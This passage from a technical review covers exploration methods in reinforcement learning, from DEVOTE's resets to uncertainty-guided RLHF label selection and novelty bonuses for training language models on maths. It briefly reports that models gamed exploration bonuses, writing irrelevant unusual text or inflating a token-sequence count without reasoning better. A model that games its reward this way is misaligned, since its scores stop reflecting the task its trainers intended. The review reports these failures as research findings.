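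DEVOTE counters this with *soft resets*. At fixed intervals, it replaces each weight with a mixture of the old weight and a new random one, half of each in the standard version. It resets only h and the network that chooses exploratory actions, so the agent keeps what it has learned about rewards.

In a U-shaped maze without rewards, stronger resets let the agent cover more of the maze. In one mapped pair of runs, both agents first explored the area around the start. Then the agent with resets moved into the other corridor, while the agent without them stayed near the start. Dormant units only partly explain the poor exploration, since moderate resets almost eliminated them and the agent still explored too little.

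A low score in other experiments doesn't necessarily mean that the agent's uncertainty estimate was poor. The agent may have had a good estimate and failed to act on it.

### Removing one component at a time

The researchers then removed the components one by one from the full agent and measured how much of the state space it visited. There were no rewards, so only the exploration signal guided the agent. The tasks were a 50 × 50 DeepSea grid, a spiral maze, and Cheetah, where they counted the combinations of horizontal and vertical speed that the agent reached.

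The separate losses helped on all three tasks, but the other components mattered more on some tasks than others. On DeepSea the Fourier prior mattered little, because each cell has its own input and almost any random function gives different cells different outputs. In the spiral maze the resets mattered most, since the unexplored part keeps moving as the agent advances. On Cheetah, which has 17 inputs, the prior and the losses mattered more than the resets.

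This is the most direct evidence so far that improving an uncertainty estimate can improve exploration. On Cheetah, replacing the random prior changed only how the agent judged novelty, and coverage rose. But the improvement depended on the length scale. The best of the four values tried was 1 in the spiral maze and 7.5 on Cheetah. The researchers chose the value for each task after a preliminary search on exploration performance, so the right value for a new task would not be known in advance.

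### DEVOTE against other agents

Diaz-Bone and colleagues also compared the full agent with four others, all built on soft actor-critic (SAC), using five seeds. Plain SAC explores only through random variation in its actions. The other three were RND, a Thompson sampling ensemble with ordinary random priors, and a version of SOMBRL, which adds a bonus for uncertainty about the next state.

| Task without rewards | Result |
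|---|---|
| DeepSea | DEVOTE matched the best of the other agents; RND did better than SAC; Thompson sampling helped little |
| Spiral maze | DEVOTE had the highest coverage; Thompson sampling did well; RND failed |
| Cheetah | DEVOTE had the highest coverage; RND did better than SAC; Thompson sampling helped little |

SOMBRL improved on SAC in all three tasks but fell behind DEVOTE in the maze and on Cheetah. The researchers used a modified version of SOMBRL, which they trained on real experience with an added bonus instead of on simulated experience from its model.

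Two other tasks included rewards that help the agent learn a useful skill but can leave it stuck. In one, a four-legged robot earns rewards for moving towards a goal behind a wall. In the other, a robot arm earns rewards for lifting a cube but gets no information about where to take it. DEVOTE had the highest returns on both after 40 million steps. RND was the only other agent that solved the first task, but on the second it moved the cube to fewer places than plain SAC did.

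The comparison with RND is the most interesting because the two bonuses are closely related. RND's prediction error is the same kind of residual, and Diaz-Bone and colleagues describe RND as a simple case of their method, DEVOTE. DEVOTE mainly adds the resets and several random functions with a chosen smoothness.

RND's failure in the spiral maze may therefore have little to do with its estimate of novelty. Resets were the most important component there, and the description of the RND agent does not mention any. The RND agent also used an ordinary ReLU target, while DEVOTE had a length scale selected for each task. An RND agent with resets and a Fourier target would have been a fairer comparison.

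The researchers say they have no theoretical guarantees and have tested only tasks where the agent receives positions and speeds directly. The distance between two camera images is a poor measure of how similar the situations are, so the simple length scale may not work for image inputs.

### A less faithful signal that worked better

DEVOTE's final agent also carries back the absolute value of the residual, which goes against the idea of an accurate posterior. In the version described above, residuals can be positive or negative. If g is 0.8 for the unplayed machine under one index and −0.8 under another, h for the door is 0.72 under the first and −0.72 under the second. Together the indices describe a spread of plausible Q-values, some above the estimate and some below. With absolute values, both indices give the door a bonus of 0.72. This worked better than signed residuals in the spiral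 maze and on Cheetah.

The absolute version overestimates uncertainty over long paths because residuals with opposite signs no longer cancel. Adding standard deviations instead of variances is nearly the same mistake, and it made O'Donoghue and colleagues' agent slow to abandon a long, unrewarding path.

The two results are compatible because the tests favour different behaviour. In O'Donoghue and colleagues' task, every extra visit to the long path reduced the agent's reward. In the tests without rewards, the agent has no penalty for overrating a long unexplored path, and its score counts every new state it finds along the way. Diaz-Bone and colleagues also found the absolute signal more stable to train. They did not report the same comparison for the two tasks with rewards, where overrating a path could reduce the agent's reward.

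Van der Vaart's agents did better with less uncertainty than the formula gave them, while DEVOTE did better with more. Both results conflict with the view that an agent explores best when its posterior is most accurate. Similarly, *Bad Values but Good Behavior* showed that badly wrong reward estimates can still lead to the best action in linear bandits. An exploration signal has to rank the agent's options usefully and be learnable by a network, and accuracy helps only if it improves the ranking or makes the signal easier to learn.

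The absolute signal also brings DEVOTE closer to the novelty bonuses it is meant to improve on. The residual depends on which states and actions the agent has tried, not on the rewards it received. Without its sign, it measures only how much unfamiliar territory lies ahead and no longer describes a set of plausible Q-functions from which the agent could sample. A visit count propagated back in the same way would measure much the same thing. Diaz-Bone and colleagues could have tested this directly on DeepSea, where exact counts are easy to keep, but their comparison did not include a count-based agent.

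## Evidence from training language models

A language model writes its response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train the model to imitate text and then often improve it with reinforcement learning. In this second stage, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. The model explores by writing different responses to the same prompt.

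In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people choose the better of two responses. A *reward model* learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to write responses with a high predicted reward. Labels are scarce because each one takes a person's time, so the agent should explore by asking about pairs that will teach it a lot.

In the other setting, a program checks the model's final answer, such as the answer to a maths problem, so feedback takes almost no effort to get. But the model tends to settle on a few kinds of solution, and it can't learn from a correct solution that it never writes.

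### Choosing which responses to compare

A reward model typically gives each response a reward r and predicts that a person will prefer Y to Y′ with probability

e^r(Y) / (e^r(Y) + e^r(Y′))

A response with a reward of 1 should therefore beat one with a reward of 0 in 73% of comparisons. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) tested whether uncertainty about the reward r helps an agent choose which comparisons to ask for. For each prompt, Google's Gemini Nano model wrote 100 candidate responses, and the agent picked two to compare.

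| Rule | How it picks the two responses |
|---|---|
| Passive | At random |
| Boltzmann | At random, but favouring responses with a high predicted reward |
| Infomax | The pair whose predicted preference varies most across an ensemble |
| Double Thompson sampling | The favourites of two randomly drawn ensemble members |

The ensemble had ten *heads*, small networks that take the language model's last-layer activations as input. Boltzmann exploration used a single head.

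Double Thompson sampling did best over five seeds. It needed only about a tenth as many labels to match what passive exploration achieved with 30,000. It also clearly beat Boltzmann exploration, the best rule found that uses no uncertainty estimate. After 40,000 labels, the ensemble predicted individual preferences about as well as a single head, but its joint predictions were much better. The gain therefore probably came from choosing better queries rather than from more accurate average predictions.

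Infomax started well and then fell far behind, although it used the same kind of ensemble. An example with two heads and four responses shows how this can happen.

| Response | Reward from head 1 | Reward from head 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| B | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| C | −1.0 | −3.0 |
| D | −3.0 | −1.0 |

One head predicts an 88% chance that C beats D, and the other predicts 12%. Their predictions that A beats B are closer, at 62% and 38%. Infomax selects C and D for comparison because the heads' predictions differ most on that pair, even though both heads rate them as the two worst responses. This is the same mistake the shop made when it kept testing a customer's lower preferences. Double Thompson sampling selects A and B, the responses the heads rate highest.

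### A tenfold saving in labels

In this first study, the language model itself never changed. The agent simply picked the best of 100 responses according to its reward model. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, went on to train the language model too, using a version of Google's Gemma with nine billion parameters and 200,000 prompts on subjects such as writing, coding and science. For each prompt, their agent does the following:

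1. The language model writes 16 responses, which form 120 possible pairs.
2. Each of 100 heads predicts the preference for every pair.
3. The agent requests a label for the pair whose predictions have the highest variance.

After every 64 labels, the agent updates both the reward model and the language model. The heads form an ensemble with randomised prior functions on top of a shared estimate. The ensemble has 100 fixed networks and 100 trained ones. They are small and share the language model's activations, so together they add less than 5% to its parameter count.

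With fewer than 20,000 labels, this agent matched an offline agent trained on 200,000. The offline agent collects all its labels on responses from the original language model, trains a reward model on them, and then trains the language model. Both agents' scores are win rates against the original model.

The paper also projects a 1,000-fold saving, with a million labels doing the work of a billion. This is an extrapolation. Asghari and colleagues fitted the curve

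win rate = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b)

to each agent's results, where n is the number of labels and a and b are constants. For the saving to grow from 10-fold at 20,000 labels to 1,000-fold at a million, b must be about 2.2 times as large for the exploring agent as for the offline one. If the true ratio were 1.8, the saving at a million labels would be about 230-fold. The curve also assumes that both win rates keep rising towards 100%, whereas every curve in the 2024 study seemed to level off. And a billion labels is 5,000 times the largest number that the offline agent received.

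### Exploration or online updating?

Even the tenfold saving reflects two changes, exploration and updating the models as labels arrive. An offline reward model is trained only on the original model's responses, so it may score the improved model's responses inaccurately. Asghari and colleagues therefore included an online agent that, like the exploring agent, writes 16 responses per prompt and updates after every 64 labels, but requests a label for a random pair of responses.

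The online agent did much better than the offline one, and the exploring agent did better still. The paper plots all the win rates but reports the reduction in labels only relative to offline training. Because that reduction includes the benefit of training online, exploration alone must account for only part of it.

In earlier versions of online training, performance collapsed after some number of batches. The language model learns from each pair of responses in both orders, and the strength of each update is the predicted preference minus ½. With a preference of 0.7, the two updates have strengths of 0.2 and −0.2, which cancel. Asghari and colleagues add a small positive constant to both, so that on balance training makes the sampled responses slightly more likely. This prevented the collapse without a lower learning rate.

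Comparing the two online agents comes close to testing one component in isolation. They generate the same number of responses and receive the same number of labels, and they have nearly the same number of parameters. The exploring agent has a deeper head for its main estimate, but deeper heads did not improve the other agents.

This comparison does not show whether the agent needs an uncertainty estimate or just a varied pair of responses. In one of the paper's examples, the prompt is to classify a remark about drinking water as positive or negative. The lowest-variance pair is "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the highest-variance pair is "positive" and "Neutral." The heads were still untrained at this point, so their disagreement could reflect only how differently the language model represents the two responses. A rule that picks the two least similar responses might have chosen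 much the same pairs, at least early on. Asghari and colleagues did not include such a rule among their four main agents.

This way of choosing pairs is essentially infomax, which did poorly in the long run when tested in 2024. Perhaps it works better here because the language model keeps improving, so bad responses become rarer among the 16 candidates and the agent wastes fewer labels comparing them. Testing double Thompson sampling in the newer setup would help settle this.

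In both studies, a reward model also stood in for the people who would supply the labels. It was built on a larger language model and trained on real human choices. This simulator was not unrealistically consistent, since in the 2024 study it gave the same answer to a repeated question only about 62% of the time. But it drew its choices from the same formula that the agents used to predict them, so the agents had the right model of the noise from the start, unlike the Q-learning agents in the temperature experiments. The simulator's choices also determined the final win rates, so the results show how quickly the agents learned to produce responses the simulator would choose, and people may be harder to predict.

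Feng and Fu (2025), in *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation*, prove that a form of Thompson sampling has regret of order √T over T comparisons. In their algorithm, one of the two responses can come from an older policy, which serves as a baseline for the new one. The proof assumes that the agent can sample from its exact posterior and that its class of value functions contains the true one. The bound grows with a constant that is large when some preferences are nearly certain, since such comparisons reveal little about how much better the preferred response is.

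### Why trained models give fewer different answers

*Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO) is a common method for training language models on questions with checkable answers. The model writes a group of answers to each question, and each answer's score is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If all the answers are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

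*Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (Song, Kempe and Munos, 2025) compared a whole training run with the same number of samples from the untrained model. The model in training solved new questions faster at first, but by the end it had solved fewer in total. It also gave fewer different answers to questions it had never solved, even though those questions had provided no learning signal. Apparently, the loss of variety that the model learns on solved questions carries over to unsolved ones.

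A loss of variety matters when a user can make several attempts at a problem. If a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, it has an 81% chance of solving it at least once in 32 attempts. More attempts don't help a model that gives the same wrong answer every time. Researchers measure success over repeated attempts with *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

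### Counting final answers

There are far too many possible solutions to count. Song and colleagues noticed, however, that even a large number of attempts produced fewer than 50 different final answers per question on average. They therefore count answers and add a bonus to each score:

c × min(1, 1/√N)

Here N is how often the model has given this answer to this question, and c is 0.1 or 0.2 depending on the model.

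With this bonus, the models solved more of the training questions, but their test results did not improve consistently. Song and colleagues think the bonus shrinks too slowly. A checker always marks the same answer the same way, so one attempt removes all uncertainty about whether it is correct. Yet a wrong answer the model has given 100 times still earns a tenth of the full bonus.

They tried three alternatives. The first subtracts a constant from the bonus, so with a constant of 0.5, an answer gets a penalty once the model has given it more than four times. The second subtracts the average bonus of the other answers in the group. The third keeps no history and penalises an answer based on how many others in the current group match it.

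The table shows test results at the end of training on two question sets, MATH and the harder DAPO. Each cell gives the percentage of test problems solved in one attempt and within 32 attempts, averaged over three seeds and several mathematics tests.

| Method | Llama 8B, MATH | Llama 8B, DAPO | Qwen 7B, MATH | Qwen 7B, DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 21.5 / 39.5 | 19.6 / 36.2 | 38.1 / 59.3 | 39.9 / 58.0 |
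| Count bonus | 23.3 / 42.5 | 20.8 / 38.8 | 37.2 / 58.2 | 39.2 / 58.0 |
| Count bonus minus group average | 23.3 / 41.4 | 22.1 / 37.2 | 38.7 / 58.6 | 40.7 / 60.3 |
| Count bonus minus constant | 22.8 / 41.7 | 24.2 / 39.3 | 39.1 / 57.8 | 41.9 / 58.9 |
| Penalty for repeats in the group | 23.8 / 42.6 | 22.7 / 41.0 | 38.2 / 61.0 | 41.2 / 59.4 |

Subtracting a constant gives the best average for a single attempt, 2.2 points above no bonus. This lead shrinks to just over 1.5 points if we compare each method's best checkpoint instead of its last, so part of the benefit is that the model deteriorates less late in training. For 32 attempts, the penalty for repeats has the best average. It has no memory of earlier attempts, so it can't represent what the model has yet to learn. Its success suggests that much of the benefit comes from keeping the answers varied.

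Song and colleagues also analyse a bandit whose K arms represent written solutions and whose outcomes, of which there are only m, represent final answers. Without further assumptions, counting outcomes doesn't help, because the agent may still have to try a large share of the arms to find the right outcome. If learning about one solution carries over to all others with the same answer, regret falls to order √(mT log T). The bonus therefore depends on the language model generalising correctly, just as the linear agent depended on its features.

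### Coin-flip counts over reasoning steps

In *Count Counts*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) estimate how familiar each point in a solution is, instead of counting final answers. Their method, MERCI, uses a coin-flip network with 20 coins, attached to a second copy of the language model. Adding a given token to a given text always produces the same new text, so the agent has no uncertainty about transitions. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the uncertainty Bellman equation only has to add up the uncertainty about rewards, and they use the network's estimate of 1/N for that uncertainty.

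The bonus for a solution of length l is

√(sum of the estimated 1/N over selected tokens / l)

The method selects the 30% of tokens with the highest estimates, keeps only those in continuous stretches, and removes irrelevant material, such as computer code in a task without a code interpreter. A solution benefits only if its bonus is above the average for solutions to the same question. A cap keeps the bonus from outweighing correctness. For example, a wrong answer scored −1 can rise to −0.5 at most.

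The connection to the uncertainty Bellman equation is weaker than it appears. In the maths task, only the final answer earns a reward, and the agent can know this in advance, so its uncertainty about the rewards of earlier tokens should be zero. Zhang and colleagues use novelty, measured by the coin-flip network, as a substitute for reward uncertainty.

For a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model trained for mathematics, adding MERCI to GRPO raised the average share of correct answers on six benchmarks from 40.5% to 42.2%. Adding it to DAPO, a refined version of GRPO that shares its name with the question set, raised the average from 42.2% to 44.9%. For a Llama model trained to write database queries, adding MERCI to GRPO raised accuracy from 60.7% to 63.0% on the benchmark used for training and from 74.7% to 78.0% on a new one. With DAPO, the gains on both database benchmarks were less than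 one point.

Zhang and colleagues also changed parts of the method one at a time. The table gives average accuracy on the six mathematics benchmarks, with GRPO used in every case.

| Version | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No bonus | 40.5% |
| Full method | 42.2% |
| Standard deviations added instead of variances | 41.9% |
| No selection of the highest or continuous tokens | 41.2% |
| Separate bonus for each token | 39.3% |
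| No removal of irrelevant material | 38.9% |

When irrelevant material was not filtered out, the bonus was harmful overall. The model could earn it by writing unusual text irrelevant to the answer, much as the step counter in MiniHack made every observation look new. The filter solves this by using knowledge of the task that the uncertainty estimate lacks.

Adding variances made less difference than it did for O'Donoghue and colleagues. The method also divides the bonus by the solution's length, so a longer solution with the same uncertainty per token doesn't get a larger bonus. Adding variances raised the share of problems solved at least once by 1.2 points on average, and nearly all of that gain came from one extra problem on each of two 30-problem exams.

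### Disagreement between value estimates

Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) also started with counts in *CDE*. They turned each solution into a list of numbers, used hashing to assign it to a cell, and counted the solutions in each cell. Their histogram of visits per cell shows that most solutions landed in the same cell or in neighbouring ones, so the counts hardly distinguished them. This is good evidence against this representation, but not against counts in general. Song and colleagues' counts of final answers don't have this problem.

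Dai and colleagues also rejected elliptical bonuses as too expensive for high-dimensional representations, a problem that Tuyls and colleagues avoid by compressing the activations.

CDE's alternative works with *Proximal Policy Optimization* (PPO), a training method that uses a second network, the *critic*, to predict the final reward from an unfinished solution. They gave the critic several heads, each trained on a random part of the data. The bonus B is the standard deviation of the heads' predictions, and the agent adds

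ω × min(|A|/κ, αB)

to A, the usual score for a token. The constants ω, κ and α control the size of the bonus and keep it from dominating the score. For linear models, Dai and colleagues prove that this disagreement approaches the elliptical bonus.

The test used a four-billion-parameter Qwen model and four mathematics benchmarks. The average score was 46.5 with ordinary PPO, 46.6 with two heads, 48.5 with four, 48.1 with eight and 48.6 with 16. Disagreement between the heads fell during training and was lower on the training questions than on new ones, as expected if it reflects a lack of data. Training every head on all the data worked about as well as giving each head half, so most of the useful disagreement may come from the heads' different starting weights.

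The gain of about two points may not all come from exploration. The agent also averages the heads' predictions when it calculates A, and an average of 16 estimates can be more accurate than a single one. The main comparison doesn't include an agent with 16 heads and no bonus, which would show how much the averaging contributes. Voting among the heads made it similarly hard to tell how much of Bootstrapped DQN's gain on Atari came from exploration.

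Dai and colleagues also tried a simpler bonus with GRPO, which has no critic. It rewards solutions to which the language model itself gave a low probability:

−(1/T) × sum of the log probabilities of the solution's T tokens

This raised the average from 48.2 to 50.6, a slightly larger gain than the critic's heads gave, although the two methods used different training algorithms. A low probability isn't evidence of epistemic uncertainty, because if there are a thousand equally good ways to word a proof, each has a low probability however much data the model was trained on. The bonus gave no average improvement when its weight stayed constant throughout training, and it worked best when it started strong and was reduced in steps.

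Counts can also apply within a single solution. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Think Longer to Explore Deeper*, count how many different short token sequences a solution contains. When they rewarded this count directly, the model learned to raise it without reasoning better. They instead penalise repetition and wrong answers that are too short, and report average gains of 4.4% on mathematics-style reasoning tasks like those in training and 2.7% on others. The method makes the model search longer before it answers, but doesn't estimate what the model has yet to learn.

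We can't tell from the studies with checkable answers whether epistemic estimates work better than counts. Song and colleagues compare different uses of counts, while the main benchmark results for MERCI and CDE compare each bonus with training without one. Their models, questions and training methods also differ, and their gains are similar, at about two points. A direct test would train the same model twice, once with a bonus based on answer counts and once with a bonus based on the disagreement between heads, after tuning both bonuses equally well.

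### Posterior sampling in words

Language models can also act as agents that explore an unfamiliar task without further training. *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents* (Arumugam and Griffiths, 2025) uses them to carry out PSRL, the extension of Thompson sampling that draws a complete model of the task before each episode. One language model maintains a written description of the agent's knowledge and uncertainty. A second uses the description to generate one plausible version of the task, and a third chooses actions as if that version were true. After the episode, the first model revises the description.

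In Wordle, for instance, the description covers what the agent knows about the hidden word, and a sample is one word that fits the clues so far. In tasks with few states, the researchers can describe the agent's beliefs as Dirichlet distributions. This leads the language model to keep visit counts in its notes, so the counts are part of the posterior in these tasks.

On tasks that require careful exploration, these agents did considerably better than earlier designs that leave the exploration strategy to the language model. In a task with random transitions, the same algorithm had regret that grew in proportion to the number of episodes when it used GPT-4o, but about as low as that of ordinary PSRL when it used o1-mini, a stronger reasoning model. o1-mini may have been better at planning as well as at keeping track of uncertainty. Arumugam and Griffiths found that performance in random environments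 still deteriorated as the number of states and actions grew, which they attribute to poor planning.
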